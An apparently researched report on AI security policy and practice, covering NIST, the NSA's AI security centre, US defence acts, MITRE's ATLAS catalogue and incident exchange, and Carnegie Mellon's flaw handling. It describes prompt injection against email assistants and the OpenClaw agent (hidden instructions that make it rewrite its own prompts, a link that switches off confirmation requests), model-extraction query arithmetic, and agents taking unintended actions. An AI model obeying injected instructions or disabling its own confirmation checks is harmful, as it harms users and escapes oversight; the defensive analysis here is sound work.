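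Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise 12 unread messages, and it then forwards a contract to an outside address. The user's request didn't call for forwarding anything, and the log of what the model read may show a hidden instruction in the seventh message. But forwarding the contract would be normal if the user had earlier told the assistant to send all contracts to a lawyer, so the log must also include standing instructions. Requiring the user's approval before the assistant sends anything to a new address is safer still, because it works even if nobody detects the hidden instruction.

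Evidence about an AI agent's actions is often split among several companies. The model's supplier may hold the prompt and the answer, while the mail server of the company using the agent records any email it forwarded, and another firm runs the calendar or payment tool. NIST has not decided who should collect which evidence. More than 400 people attended its workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring, evidence collection and the division of responsibilities as future work. NIST has also published key practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of models.

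NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has helped some developers directly. By January 2026 it had reported security flaws to three leading American AI companies, according to the NIST workshop slides. One was a chain of weaknesses that could have let an attacker take over ChatGPT's agent mode. The companies fixed all of the flaws. This is better evidence of a benefit to industry than most detection tools have, but the centre found the flaws by attacking the products itself, and smaller companies can't count on it to test theirs. In January 2026 the centre also asked the public how to limit and monitor what agents can reach, to inform future voluntary guidelines.

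### A customer who may be copying the model

Suppose the company also sells other firms access to its phishing filter through an interface that returns a score from 0 (harmless) to 1 (phishing) for each message. The company charges a tenth of a cent per message. It has 500 customers, and a typical one sends 20,000 messages a month. A customer who joined last month has sent 600,000. That customer has paid $600 and could now have enough scored examples to train a copy of the filter.

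Billing records show the number of messages and little else. To investigate, the company needs four things for each query:

- the account, payment method and network address, to find accounts that belong together
- the exact time, to recognise automated sending
- the message, or a fingerprint that allows comparison with similar messages
- the score and the version of the filter

It then compares the new customer with the others. The figures here are invented, but the reasoning applies to most classifiers.

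| Measure | Typical customer | New customer | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages in a month | 20,000 | 600,000 | The firm is checking an archive of old mail |
| Near-duplicates | 40% | 1% | It removed duplicates first to save money |
| Scores between 0.4 and 0.6 | 2% | 25% | It sends only messages that its own filter found doubtful |
| Messages sent again with small edits | Almost none | 15% | It has hired a red team |

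Ordinary mail contains many duplicate newsletters and automatic notices. Someone copying the filter learns nothing from submitting the same message twice, so their traffic lacks these duplicates. Uncertain scores help the copier find the boundary between harmless and malicious mail, and small edits show which words move a message across it.

A security company evaluating the filter before buying it could match the suspect on every indicator. It would use a large, varied collection of messages with many hard cases, and edit messages to see how easily the filter could be fooled. The vendor cannot tell from the logs what the customer plans to do with the answers, so it has to ask. It can limit the account to a normal volume while it waits for a reply. With one copier among 500 customers, even a test with a 2% false positive rate would flag about ten innocent firms, so cutting off every flagged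 account would be a mistake.

A careful attacker would also avoid the high volume. Sixty accounts sending 10,000 messages each would collect the same 600,000 examples, and each account would send fewer messages than average. The company might find shared payment cards or addresses, and it could also look for accounts whose messages never overlap. Ordinary customers receive many of the same mass mailings, but if an attacker divides one list among 60 accounts, those accounts may have no messages in common.

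Limits on volume protect simple models least. The linear malware detector described earlier, which adds up 1,000 weighted measurements, is an extreme case. An attacker who could set its measurements freely and see its exact score would need only 1,001 queries to copy it exactly:

- One query with every measurement at zero gives the detector's fixed starting score.
- 1,000 queries, each with a single measurement set to 1, give the weights, because each score differs from the starting score by exactly one weight.

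The company could return only "malicious" or "harmless" instead of a score. The attacker would then have to search for the value of each measurement at which the verdict changes, halving the range with every query. Ten queries narrow the range to about a thousandth, so the attack would take roughly 10,000 queries. That is ten times the effort, but still only half a typical customer's monthly use. Removing the score would also hurt honest customers who rely on it, for instance to decide which messages a person should read first.

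Vassilev and colleagues list limiting queries and detecting suspicious ones among the defences against extraction, but warn that motivated attackers with enough resources can get around them. These defences would probably make the phishing filter harder to copy and catch customers who try to copy it carelessly.

### What is voluntary, and the objections

Dioptra, the taxonomy and the profile are voluntary for private companies, as are the control overlays that NIST is writing to turn general advice into specific security measures for AI. Federal agencies, however, must already apply NIST's catalogue of security controls to their own systems. *NIST Draft Cybersecurity Framework for AI* (2026), by the consultancy KPMG, suggests that regulators and others may still use the voluntary profile as a benchmark for whether a company has taken reasonable care.

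The most common complaint is about effort. Security chiefs told NIST that they were already fully occupied with current operations, and that their staff and the AI staff had little training in common. NIST responds by ranking the work by priority and building on existing practice. In its January slides for the overlays, NIST says that the controls for AI systems "will largely be similar" to those for any software. This is fair for file stores and access logs, but less so for poisoned data or injected prompts. NIST also assumes that organisations using the overlays already have a security programme and the agency's "moderate" set of controls. Many small AI companies probably don't, and NIST asked the workshop whether this was the right starting point.

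Storage is a minor part of the cost. A million queries a day at four kilobytes each take up about 1.5 terabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary disk. Paying people to investigate the alerts costs far more.

Privacy is a harder problem, because the phishing filter's log would contain other firms' email, including messages from people who never agreed to its use. The log would also be worth stealing, since it would give anyone trying to copy the filter a complete set of queries and scores they would otherwise have to buy. A company can reduce the danger by deleting the text after a few weeks and keeping only fingerprints. An ordinary hash finds exact repeats but misses a message with one changed word. A fingerprint that matches similar messages would catch the edited copy, but it reveals more about the content. Early deletion also helps an attacker who spreads the queries over a year. In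 its workshop material, NIST mentions both the value of metadata for defence and the danger of exposing sensitive data while building defensive tools, but does not say how long a company should keep its users' queries.

Another objection is that nobody has shown how well many of these detectors work against real attackers. NIST (2026) partly answered this in June, when it announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. According to NIST, the proof supports a move to continuous monitoring and updating. That is a good argument against installing a defence once and trusting it for years, but it doesn't show how often a particular monitor is right. The objection applies less to signatures on model files, access logs and limits on an agent's permissions, which are established methods from ordinary computer security and don't depend on a statistical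 guess about what an attack looks like. A company with a small budget should start with those. It can then run detectors for poisoning, extraction or injection on its own traffic for a few months, without letting them block anyone, and count the false alarms before acting on their alerts.

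## The NSA's AI security centre and its work with developers and defence contractors

NIST's guidance draws on published research, so it covers attacks that are known to be possible. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, so it may also know which attacks a foreign government is preparing. It helps protect national security systems, the networks that carry classified information or support military and intelligence work. In September 2023 its director, General Paul Nakasone, announced an Artificial Intelligence Security Center to bring together the agency's work on protecting AI. An NSA study had found that adversaries were moving quickly to exploit weaknesses in American and allied AI systems.

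According to Breaking Defense, Nakasone defined AI security as protecting AI systems "from learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing", or roughly poisoning, evasion and extraction. He placed the AI security centre inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the NSA's office for working with companies, because he regarded AI security as mainly a cybersecurity job. By October 2026 the NSA was calling the AI security centre the Super Intelligence Security Center, in line with the vocabulary NIST has adopted.

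DARPA and NIST gave companies software. The NSA's centre mainly offers knowledge of foreign attackers and advice on how to resist them.

### How a secret becomes a warning

Suppose NSA analysts intercept messages in which a foreign group discusses using accounts bought through a particular reseller to copy a company's phishing filter. The analysts' report is classified, so the company isn't allowed to read it and can't act on it. Turning the report into a warning for the company takes several steps.

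1. Analysts separate what the company needs from how the agency learned it. The company needs the reseller's name, but not the messages.
2. They consider whether the warning would expose the source. If only four people in the group knew about the reseller, a public warning would tell the group that someone was listening.
3. They look for the same fact in a source they can reveal, such as a security company's records.
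4. An official with the authority to declassify information approves a shortened version, and the agency decides how widely to share it.

Public advisories reach the widest audience, and several agencies often issue them together. In October 2026 the NSA joined the FBI and others in issuing an advisory on hackers linked to the Chinese government. The announcement's keywords include the names of tools and files, such as EBurst and DC.exe, that defenders can search for (NSA, 2026). However, attackers can also read advisories, and they can rename a file in seconds.

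Alternatively, NSA analysts and a company's own analysts can compare what they have seen in a closed exchange. This can preserve more detail, and the company can answer questions that the NSA can't, such as how many accounts came through the reseller. An NSA official, Jami Wise, described one such case at a conference in 2024. The agency knew that attackers were targeting a partner company's product, so it bought one of the devices for its experts to examine while working with four industry partners on countermeasures. Buying the device may also have helped with secrecy, since the agency can disclose a flaw found in its own tests without mentioning an intercept. But Wise was describing a threat to critical infrastructure, and nothing in her account suggests an attack on an AI system.

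A good warning can make an existing detector much more useful. Suppose one of the phishing filter's 500 customers is copying it, and a test catches the copier but wrongly flags 2% of innocent customers. Suppose the NSA's warning then narrows the search to 20 customers who came through the reseller.

- Without the warning: 499 × 0.02 ≈ 10 false alarms, so about 9% of alerts are real
- With the warning: 19 × 0.02 ≈ 0.4 false alarms, so about 72% of alerts are real

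The intelligence has raised the share of attackers among the customers the company examines, which eases the base-rate problem even though the test itself hasn't improved. The benefit lasts only until the group changes resellers.

### Why the centre chose a few large developers

By September 2024 the Collaboration Center had enlisted more than 1,000 cybersecurity companies. Its head, Kristina Walter, wanted far fewer partners in AI, telling The Washington Times (2024) that she was focused on "quality over quantity". She planned to tell large developers what the NSA knew about governments attacking or misusing AI, so that the developers could disrupt the activity at scale. A developer that closes an attacker's accounts protects everyone who uses its model, while warning one customer protects only that customer.

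Secrecy is another reason to keep the group small. If each partner independently had a 1% chance of leaking a warning, the chance of a leak would be about 5% with five partners and almost 100% with 1,000. Closed exchanges also take a lot of analysts' time.

Walter would not name the companies, but said she chose them for their effect on national security. A small firm that adapts an open model for hospitals would probably not be chosen, and would have to rely on public guidance. Walter also planned to publish advisories jointly with AI companies, but the centre's main guidance of 2024 and 2025 carries only the names of government agencies.

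The NSA's ambitions have since grown, and a senior official said in August 2026 that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The NSA has a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing models, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the president had told the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with the same developers. A developer could therefore hear from several agencies about the same threat, apart from the NSA's duties under Executive Order 14409.

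### Guidance on running AI and protecting its data

The centre published its first guidance in April 2024, for organisations that run AI systems built by someone else. Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems* describes its main recommendations. A buyer should require the developer to supply a threat model, an account of how someone might attack the system. The buyer should log inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, and keep the logs where nobody can alter them. It should watch for unauthorised changes to the model's settings and for frequent or repetitive inputs, which may mean someone is trying to extract the model. After every update it should repeat the full evaluation, including the security tests. The advice is sensible, but each company must still decide how many repeated queries are too many.

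In May 2025 the centre turned to the data used to train and run AI. NSA (2025) issued this guidance, *AI Data Security*, with the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies and companies defend their networks, and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It covers three risks:

- the data supply chain, because data from outside may already be bad when they arrive
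- maliciously modified data, which includes poisoning
- data drift, in which the data a model meets in service gradually come to differ from its training data

Both drift and attacks can reduce a model's accuracy. A sudden fall just after one delivery of data is more suspicious than a slow decline over a year, although a patient attacker could imitate a slow decline by adding a few poisoned examples each week.

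The recommended measures include tracking the provenance of data (where they came from and what has happened to them since), signing trusted versions of the data and using trusted infrastructure. Suppose a defence contractor trains a model to find cracks in aircraft parts, using 10,000 photographs from each of three suppliers. It could apply the advice as follows.

1. When photographs arrive, the contractor records the supplier, the date and any later processing, and computes a hash of each image and label file.
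2. A data manager reviews the collection and signs the list of hashes with a private key, which the training team does not hold.
3. Before each training run, software recomputes the hashes and checks the signature. A changed file stops the run.
4. If someone corrects a label, the data manager signs a new version and keeps the old one.

The signature is needed because an intruder who can alter a label can often replace the stored hash too, but can't produce a valid signature for the new list without the private key. The provenance record is most useful after something has gone wrong. If a supplier reports a break-in last March, the contractor can find every model trained on photographs the supplier provided after that date, instead of having to suspect all its models.

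A valid signature doesn't show that the data was clean when it was signed, so someone also has to inspect the photographs before the data manager signs. If 1% of a supplier's photographs have false labels, an expert who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one. If the attacker needs to mislabel only 0.1%, the chance falls to 26%. These figures assume that the expert recognises a false label on sight. The measures therefore protect well against tampering after approval but much less well against a dishonest supplier. No one has published a measurement of whether organisations that adopted them suffered fewer attacks.

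The centre's most recent guidance covers more than attacks. In October 2026 it joined NIST, CISA and others in issuing ten practices for handling incidents while training and testing AI. The guidance uses "control incident" to mean a case in which an AI agent takes a significant real-world action that its user did not intend, such as breaking into a system it had no permission to enter (NSA, 2026). This can happen without an outside attacker, but an investigator may not know at first whether one was involved. If an email assistant forwards a contract to a stranger, the cause could be a hidden instruction or the model's own error, and the first evidence would look the same.

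### Free services for defence contractors

The NSA also gives defence contractors free security services through the Collaboration Center. A company qualifies if it has a Defense Department contract or subcontract, or access to the department's non-public information. The long-standing services protect ordinary computers, but they can also stop some attacks on machine learning infrastructure.

| Service | How it works | Where it could help with AI | What the contractor provides |
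|---|---|---|---|
| Protective DNS | Checks each internet domain that the company's computers look up, and blocks known malicious ones | An intruder sends a stolen model to a known hostile server | Its stream of domain lookups |
| Attack surface management | Scans the company's internet-facing systems for known flaws and mistakes | A model store is open to the internet by accident | Permission to scan, and a list of its systems |
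| Threat intelligence | Shares non-public warnings about foreign attackers | A group is targeting makers of a certain kind of model | Staff to act on warnings, and sometimes its own findings |

None of these services examines a model's weights or its answers. Protective DNS would not detect an evasion attack. After a prompt injection, it might stop an AI agent from contacting a listed domain, but not from sending data to an ordinary cloud storage account.

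The services probably help small subcontractors most, since these firms seldom have their own security analysts. A subcontractor could use the services for basic security and spend its own money on signing models and data. There are no public figures on how many attacks against AI systems the services have caught. AI companies that do no defence work don't qualify for them, even if foreign governments want to steal their models.

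### What the 2026 defence act requires

Guidance and free services are voluntary, but the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law, can make following that guidance a condition of doing business with the Pentagon. The act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, has two sections on AI security.

The first, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), applies to the department itself and gave it 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must address prompt injection, model extraction, tampering and "model serialization attacks", which include malicious code carried in some model files. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. A report to Congress, due by August 31, 2026, had to assess, among other things, whether commercial products that protect AI in service could defend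 military systems, so here the government may be the one adopting industry's tools.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) orders the Department of Defense to write a security framework for the AI it acquires, then require contractors to follow it by amending its procurement rules or by similar action. The framework must cover data poisoning, tampering and theft, as well as continuous monitoring and incident reporting. It will apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department, and it covers model weights, source code and training data, so a cloud company that only stores a model's weights for the department would have to comply.

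Security requirements must increase with the risk. The strictest must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, with priority for the most capable models. The secretary of defense must weigh the benefits of this protection against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Congress also told the department to consult industry and to build on NIST's standards and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the department's existing scheme for checking how contractors protect sensitive data.

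Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, the department owed Congress only a status update by June 16, 2026. CMMC started with the 2020 defence act and reached its final form in autumn 2025. At that pace, the AI rules would be complete in late 2031, long after the models they were written for had become obsolete.

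The act's June and August 2026 deadlines have passed, but suppliers may not be able to tell how much the department has done, because the report and status update go to congressional committees and the act does not require anyone to publish them. Opposition inside the Pentagon is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since Lawfare lists AI security as an area where the department and Congress appear to agree. Contractors' new duties under section 1513 begin only when the department writes them into its rules or contracts.

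Crowell & Moring expect the rules to influence the wider market because the Pentagon buys so much. This is plausible for access controls and signed model files, since a developer would rather run one secure storage system than two. It is less likely for the strictest requirements, which would be expensive to apply to products for ordinary customers.

### What the 2027 act would add

Negotiators from the two chambers released the text of the next act, then still a bill, on December 8, 2026, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). Section 234 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) provides for a pilot programme on "automated data security posture management" for AI systems. These tools search an organisation's storage for sensitive data, check who can access it and flag unsafe settings. They could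 automate part of what the May 2025 guidance recommends, though they would not normally detect a poisoned photograph.

In May, a House subcommittee had proposed a more ambitious measure, which the negotiators could change or drop. Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would have the Pentagon run a central programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. An incident would include an AI system causing unintended harm, operating outside its approved limits or nearly causing serious harm. An official would sort reports by whether they needed a local, programme-level or department-wide response. In the most serious cases, the department would have to confirm that any planned fixes were in place before it kept using the system.

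Contractors and subcontractors could report problems in good faith, and the department could not punish them "on the basis of that report alone". It could presumably still act on the flaw itself, so a company with a serious flaw might hesitate to report it. The draft requires prompt reporting but does not specify when reporting is mandatory and when it is optional. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, similarly found many of the details vague. The programme would give Congress a yearly unclassified report on the number of incidents and the main trends, which the NSA's centre does not produce.

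The same House draft set a goal of deploying new AI models on the department's main platforms within 30 days of their public release, after tests that include simulated attacks and supply chain checks. That leaves little time to look for trojans. Some detectors in IARPA's TrojAI programme also failed on models that differed from those they were tuned on, and a new model is likely to differ. Separately, a bipartisan Senate bill from October would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for the Pentagon's large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

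### Should an intelligence agency do this job?

The NSA's main qualification is that it can lawfully intercept foreign intelligence services' messages. Companies see attacks on their own systems, and security firms see attacks on their customers, but neither can lawfully intercept those messages. The NSA also has its own hackers, who know from experience which defences are hard to get past. Early warning is especially valuable for model theft, because a company can't recover a secret once someone has copied it. CISA has its own playbook for sharing information on AI incidents, but it does not collect foreign intelligence.

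The main reason for distrust of the NSA is that it also breaks into foreign systems, which gives it an interest in knowing about flaws that nobody has fixed. In 2014 NIST dropped a random number generator from its recommendations after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had built a weakness into it. In 2017 hackers whom the American and British governments linked to North Korea spread the WannaCry ransomware using a Windows exploit that the NSA had reportedly developed and then lost. Developers that let the agency test their models might fairly ask whether it will tell them about every flaw it finds.

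Walter told The Washington Times that the Collaboration Center's work with companies plays no part in offensive operations. She also rejected the idea that working with the NSA makes companies targets, saying that foreign governments attack them anyway. Both claims may well be true, but outsiders can't check the first, and she was speaking two years before the agency asked for access to every model. Her team's possible partners included OpenAI, whose board Nakasone had joined after leaving the NSA. She said the team had not dealt with him as a board member.

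Secrecy also makes the warnings harder to use. A company advised to block a reseller without seeing the evidence must decide whether to cut off paying customers on the NSA's word. If the NSA is wrong, the company bears the cost and may be unable to explain its decision to those customers. Congressional committees can see classified evidence and question the agency, but a developer's customers and most independent researchers cannot.

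There is no public evidence that the centre has detected or stopped an attack on an AI system. It has not named its AI partners, and the strongest example its officials have described involved an ordinary device. The lack of published successes is weak evidence of failure, since an agency that prevented a theft might have good reasons not to disclose it. But it leaves companies with little basis for deciding how much effort to put into a partnership. NIST's AI centre has given companies more information by disclosing the weaknesses it found in ChatGPT's agent mode.

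The arrangement may also change soon. In September 2026 the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, began to reorganise the agency into five "mission centers", including one for cybersecurity and another for AI. Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that the future of the Collaboration Center was unclear. In October the NSA's website still listed the AI security centre under the Collaboration Center. Moving the AI security centre to the AI mission center could bring its staff closer to the agency's experts on models, but might separate them from the office that knows the companies.

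## MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI and its incident exchange

Unlike the NSA, MITRE works from attacks that researchers and companies have already seen, and it publishes much of what it learns. It is a non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, and it made the APRICOT photographs for GARD. It also maintains Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a numbered list of publicly disclosed software flaws, for CISA.

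MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), is free to the public. Much of its recent growth has come through MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which is privately funded and has no government members. Companies therefore help write the catalogue, which MITRE, a government contractor, maintains.

### Goals, techniques, countermeasures and cases

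ATLAS contains four kinds of entry:

- A tactic is a goal the attacker has at one stage, such as getting into a system or stealing data.
- A technique is a way of reaching that goal. Prompt injection is one, with sub-techniques for direct and indirect (hidden) commands.
- A mitigation is a countermeasure, such as logging every query to a model.
- A case study describes one attack as a sequence of techniques, each with its tactic.

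Every entry has a code that security teams can use to refer to it. MITRE took the format from ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computers. Fourteen of the AI catalogue's original 16 tactics also came from ATT&CK (MITRE, 2021). The other two, which are specific to AI, are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, for instance by training a copy to practise on.

ATLAS had 30 techniques and 13 case studies at its launch in June 2021. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies as of September 2025. EC-Council, which trains security staff, has since counted 57 case studies and 170 techniques, probably including sub-techniques.

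### Why companies need the same words

Two organisations can suffer the same kind of attack and record it so differently that nobody searching their logs would connect the cases. For example, a prompt injection might make a bank's email assistant forward a contract to a stranger, which the bank's security team records as a "data leak through mail". A hospital's scheduling agent might upload patient files after reading a calendar invitation, which the hospital records as a "chatbot error". If both organisations recorded indirect prompt injection followed by exfiltration through an agent's tool, a computer could match the cases, and the hospital could find out how the bank stopped the leak.

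A more basic reason, according to the consultancy Thoughtworks (2026), is that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or address them only as a formality.

Matching codes show that two attacks used the same method. To learn whether the same attacker carried out both, the bank and the hospital would have to compare threat indicators, such as the address that received the files. MITRE publishes ATLAS in STIX 2.1, a standard format for threat information, so that software can handle the codes and the indicators together.

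### ShadowRay, step by step

Ray is open-source software that spreads AI work across many machines. Its jobs interface runs any code it receives without checking who sent it, and the default settings can leave it open to the internet. Researchers at the security company Oligo found that attackers had been exploiting this weakness for at least seven months. Ray's maintainer, Anyscale, had fixed four of five reported flaws but disputed the fifth, the missing login, because it intended Ray for protected networks. Security scanners did not report the fifth flaw while it was in dispute.

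MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems*, the data file behind the catalogue, breaks the campaign, known as ShadowRay, into seven steps.

| Tactic | Technique | What happened, or could have |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Active scanning (AML.T0006) | Attackers can search the internet for open Ray dashboards |
| Initial access | Exploit public-facing application (AML.T0049) | They can send their own jobs to the machines they find |
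| Collection | AI artifact collection (AML.T0035) | Researchers saw several organisations' live AI workloads within reach |
| Credential access | Unsecured credentials (AML.T0055) | Keys for cloud, payment and AI services lay unprotected on the machines |
| Exfiltration | Exfiltration via cyber means (AML.T0025) | Researchers found reverse shells, connections that let an outsider control a machine |
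| Initial access | AI supply chain compromise: model (AML.T0010.003) | Stolen keys could let attackers replace a victim's published models |
| Impact | Financial harm (AML.T0048.000) | Researchers found programs mining cryptocurrency at the victims' expense |

Most of the ShadowRay attack was ordinary hacking of machine learning infrastructure, and a firewall and a login would have stopped it. The sixth step, model replacement, is only a possibility, so it would be wrong to count ShadowRay as a real case of it. A victim would still be wise to check its published models against their signed hashes.

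ShadowRay also has an entry in MITRE ATT&CK (2024), which lists the reverse shells under running commands in Python, while ATLAS lists them under exfiltration. Either choice is defensible, but an analyst searching for one technique's code would miss the entry filed under the other. Companies that adopt the catalogue will have the same problem unless they also agree on how to apply it.

Estimates of the damage also vary. The data file lists the value of the compromised machines as nearly $1 billion. Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024), in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, give almost the same figure as the cost to users of the hijacked machines and computing time. Liaghati and Baker (2024), in a slide presentation for MITRE, put the financial impact at over $1 billion. The loss was probably much smaller than the value of the machines, because temporary use of a hijacked computer costs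 its owner less than the computer is worth.

### The incident exchange

Oligo published its findings, but many victims prefer not to disclose attacks. In October 2024 MITRE launched AI Incident Sharing, which lets organisations report attacks and accidents involving AI without revealing their identity to other members. MITRE compares it to the CVE list and to an aviation safety database it runs.

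1. Anyone can fill in a form on a public website. Colter and colleagues consider it vital to share information about the affected model or data, the system and its users, the attacker, and how someone noticed the incident.
2. MITRE stores the report in a protected database under a data sharing agreement.
3. It removes identifying details and distributes the rest to a "trusted community" of members.
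4. It considers the reporter's organisation for membership of that community.

IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative* (2024) describes organisations as getting membership in exchange for a report, but MITRE (2024) promised only to consider them for it. Members were also to get charts of trends across many incidents, though Liaghati and Baker could show only a mock-up at the launch.

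Christina Liaghati, who leads ATLAS, told IT Brew that MITRE made few fields compulsory to make reporting easy. But the resulting reports can contain too little detail to be useful. Carnegie Mellon University (2026) pointed out at a NIST workshop that an AI system's behaviour depends closely on its data, its components and the setting in which it runs, and that the cause of a failure is often hard to determine. A report that a chatbot leaked data would give another company little to look for if it omitted the model version and the text the chatbot had read.

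Anonymising reports also makes them less detailed. Suppose a report concerns a hospital group that uses an unusual model to read heart scans. Other members could probably identify the group even after MITRE deleted its name. MITRE could replace "heart scans" with "medical images", but then another user of the same model might not realise that the warning applied to them. MITRE does not explain in its descriptions of the scheme how it decides which details to remove.

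No public figures show how many members the scheme has or how many reports they have filed. Liaghati and Baker wrote that more than 150 organisations were "engaged in ATLAS", but that figure covers anyone who uses the catalogue and its tools. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2025) made faster incident sharing one of four aims for the next phase of its work. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reviewed that phase in May 2026 and gave numbers for new techniques and case studies but none for the exchange.

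Sixteen organisations took part in the 2024 project and sixteen in the phase that ended in April 2026. Ten took part in both, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase and Verizon. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are on neither list of participants. They may still send reports to the incident exchange, but if they don't, it lacks reports from the companies that see the most attacks on language models. The AI-ISAC, a dedicated information sharing and analysis centre for AI, is still only planned.

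### Additions on AI agents

Cunningham and Dotter report that the phase that ended in April 2026 produced more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, 20 case studies and ten countermeasures, many of them about agents and language models. MITRE now updates the catalogue every month. It has also started writing software that imitates prompt injection against a company's chatbot, so that defenders can practice.

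MITRE tested a faster way of investigating attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act across a user's programs without constant supervision. On February 9, 2026, it published an investigation of four attacks, the latest of which was six days old (MITRE, 2026).

- A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. The settings file contained passwords for connected services, and requests typed into the chat gave the researcher full control of the software container.
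- Researchers hid a malicious prompt in a "skill", an add-on that users download from a shared registry. They also exploited flaws in the registry's interface to make the skill look trustworthy, and its download count passed 4,000 within an hour.
- One click on a malicious link could change the agent's settings, switch off its requests for confirmation and run commands on the user's computer.
- The security company HiddenLayer hid instructions in a web page. They made the agent add further instructions to its own future prompts, so an attacker could keep sending it new orders.

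MITRE drew the attacks as one graph and looked for techniques that recurred. The common ones were prompt injection, misuse of the agent's tools and changes to its settings. A defender who blocks one of these interrupts several attacks. MITRE's recommendations include restricting an agent's use of tools while it handles untrusted data and requiring human approval for risky actions. However, MITRE was still looking for a countermeasure to changes in the agent's settings.

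Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, credits the center's project lead and research team with contributing to the investigation. MITRE reported seven new techniques unique to OpenClaw but did not mark them in its table, and at least five of the techniques in the table had been in ATLAS since September 2025. MITRE had developed those earlier techniques with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. Zenity also contributed a technique to the first update of 2026, for abusing the interfaces agents use to reach models and other services. Such companies know the subject well, but they also gain customers when agents look dangerous, so the number of new entries partly reflects what security companies are studying.

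### Laboratory demonstrations and real attacks

Researchers carried out all four OpenClaw attacks, and MITRE names no victims of criminal attacks. The main objection to the catalogue is that a security manager who works through it from top to bottom may spend money defending against attacks that nobody has tried outside a demonstration.

MITRE labels each case study as an incident or an exercise. Exercises are common. ShadowRay is an incident, but it is one of eight consecutive case studies in ATLAS, and researchers staged the other seven. Liaghati and Baker describe another real case, an evasion attack in China. Two people used a modified phone to feed fake video to a face recognition system, then sent false invoices and stole $77 million from the Shanghai tax authority.

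Since September 2025, MITRE has also given each technique one of three levels of maturity, and visitors to the website can now filter by them:

- feasible: it has worked in a research or academic setting
- demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system
- realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident

Readers can easily miss these labels. EC-Council calls all 57 entries "real-world case studies".

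The labels also record whether something has happened, not how often, so a technique that one attacker used in 2020 has the same rating as one that attackers use every week. MITRE treats maturity as a stand-in for likelihood in its OpenClaw report, but the ratings depend heavily on what people have documented. In the late 2025 edition, for example, searching journals and conference papers for information about a target was rated only "feasible", while searching preprints was rated "demonstrated", although attackers surely do both.

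Hiding all but the realized techniques would also be a mistake, because attackers can learn from published demonstrations. ATLAS lists obtaining ready-made attack software as a realized technique. One of MITRE's examples of a library that attackers could use is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which DARPA's GARD programme paid to extend. A company with limited money could start with realized techniques that apply to its own systems, then add demonstrated ones that need no special access.

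If MITRE published counts from the incident exchange, they would be a better guide to likelihood. They would still over-represent attacks that victims notice, such as those that lead to a stolen contract or a huge computing bill. A trojan may never be noticed, so a year without a report of one would be weak evidence that trojans are rare.

### How Carnegie Mellon handles flaws

Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, a research centre funded by the Defense Department, concentrates on getting flaws fixed. It launched an AI Security Incident Response Team in August 2023, which was fully operational by October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. The team focuses on AI systems used by defence and national security organisations. It deals with ordinary software flaws, weaknesses to adversarial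 machine learning, and flaws that let an attacker combine the two.

The same flaw can exist in dozens of products built on one model, but the person who finds it usually tells a single vendor. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes how the institute tries to reach the others. Anyone can report a flaw through a form on FLARE-AI, an open-source platform the institute helped develop, and choose to send the report to the institute. Its experts review the report and, if it has merit, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and vendors. The experts can then issue a CVE number and a public note so that users know about the flaw.

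Secrecy before publication protects users by giving suppliers time to prepare a fix. The head of the institute's CERT division told Federal News Network, in *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question*, that it had received numerous reports about AI systems and that all of them were under embargo at the time. Little is therefore public about the team's results, but a finished case ends in a public note that names the product. Reports to MITRE's exchange, by contrast, remain anonymous and go only to members.

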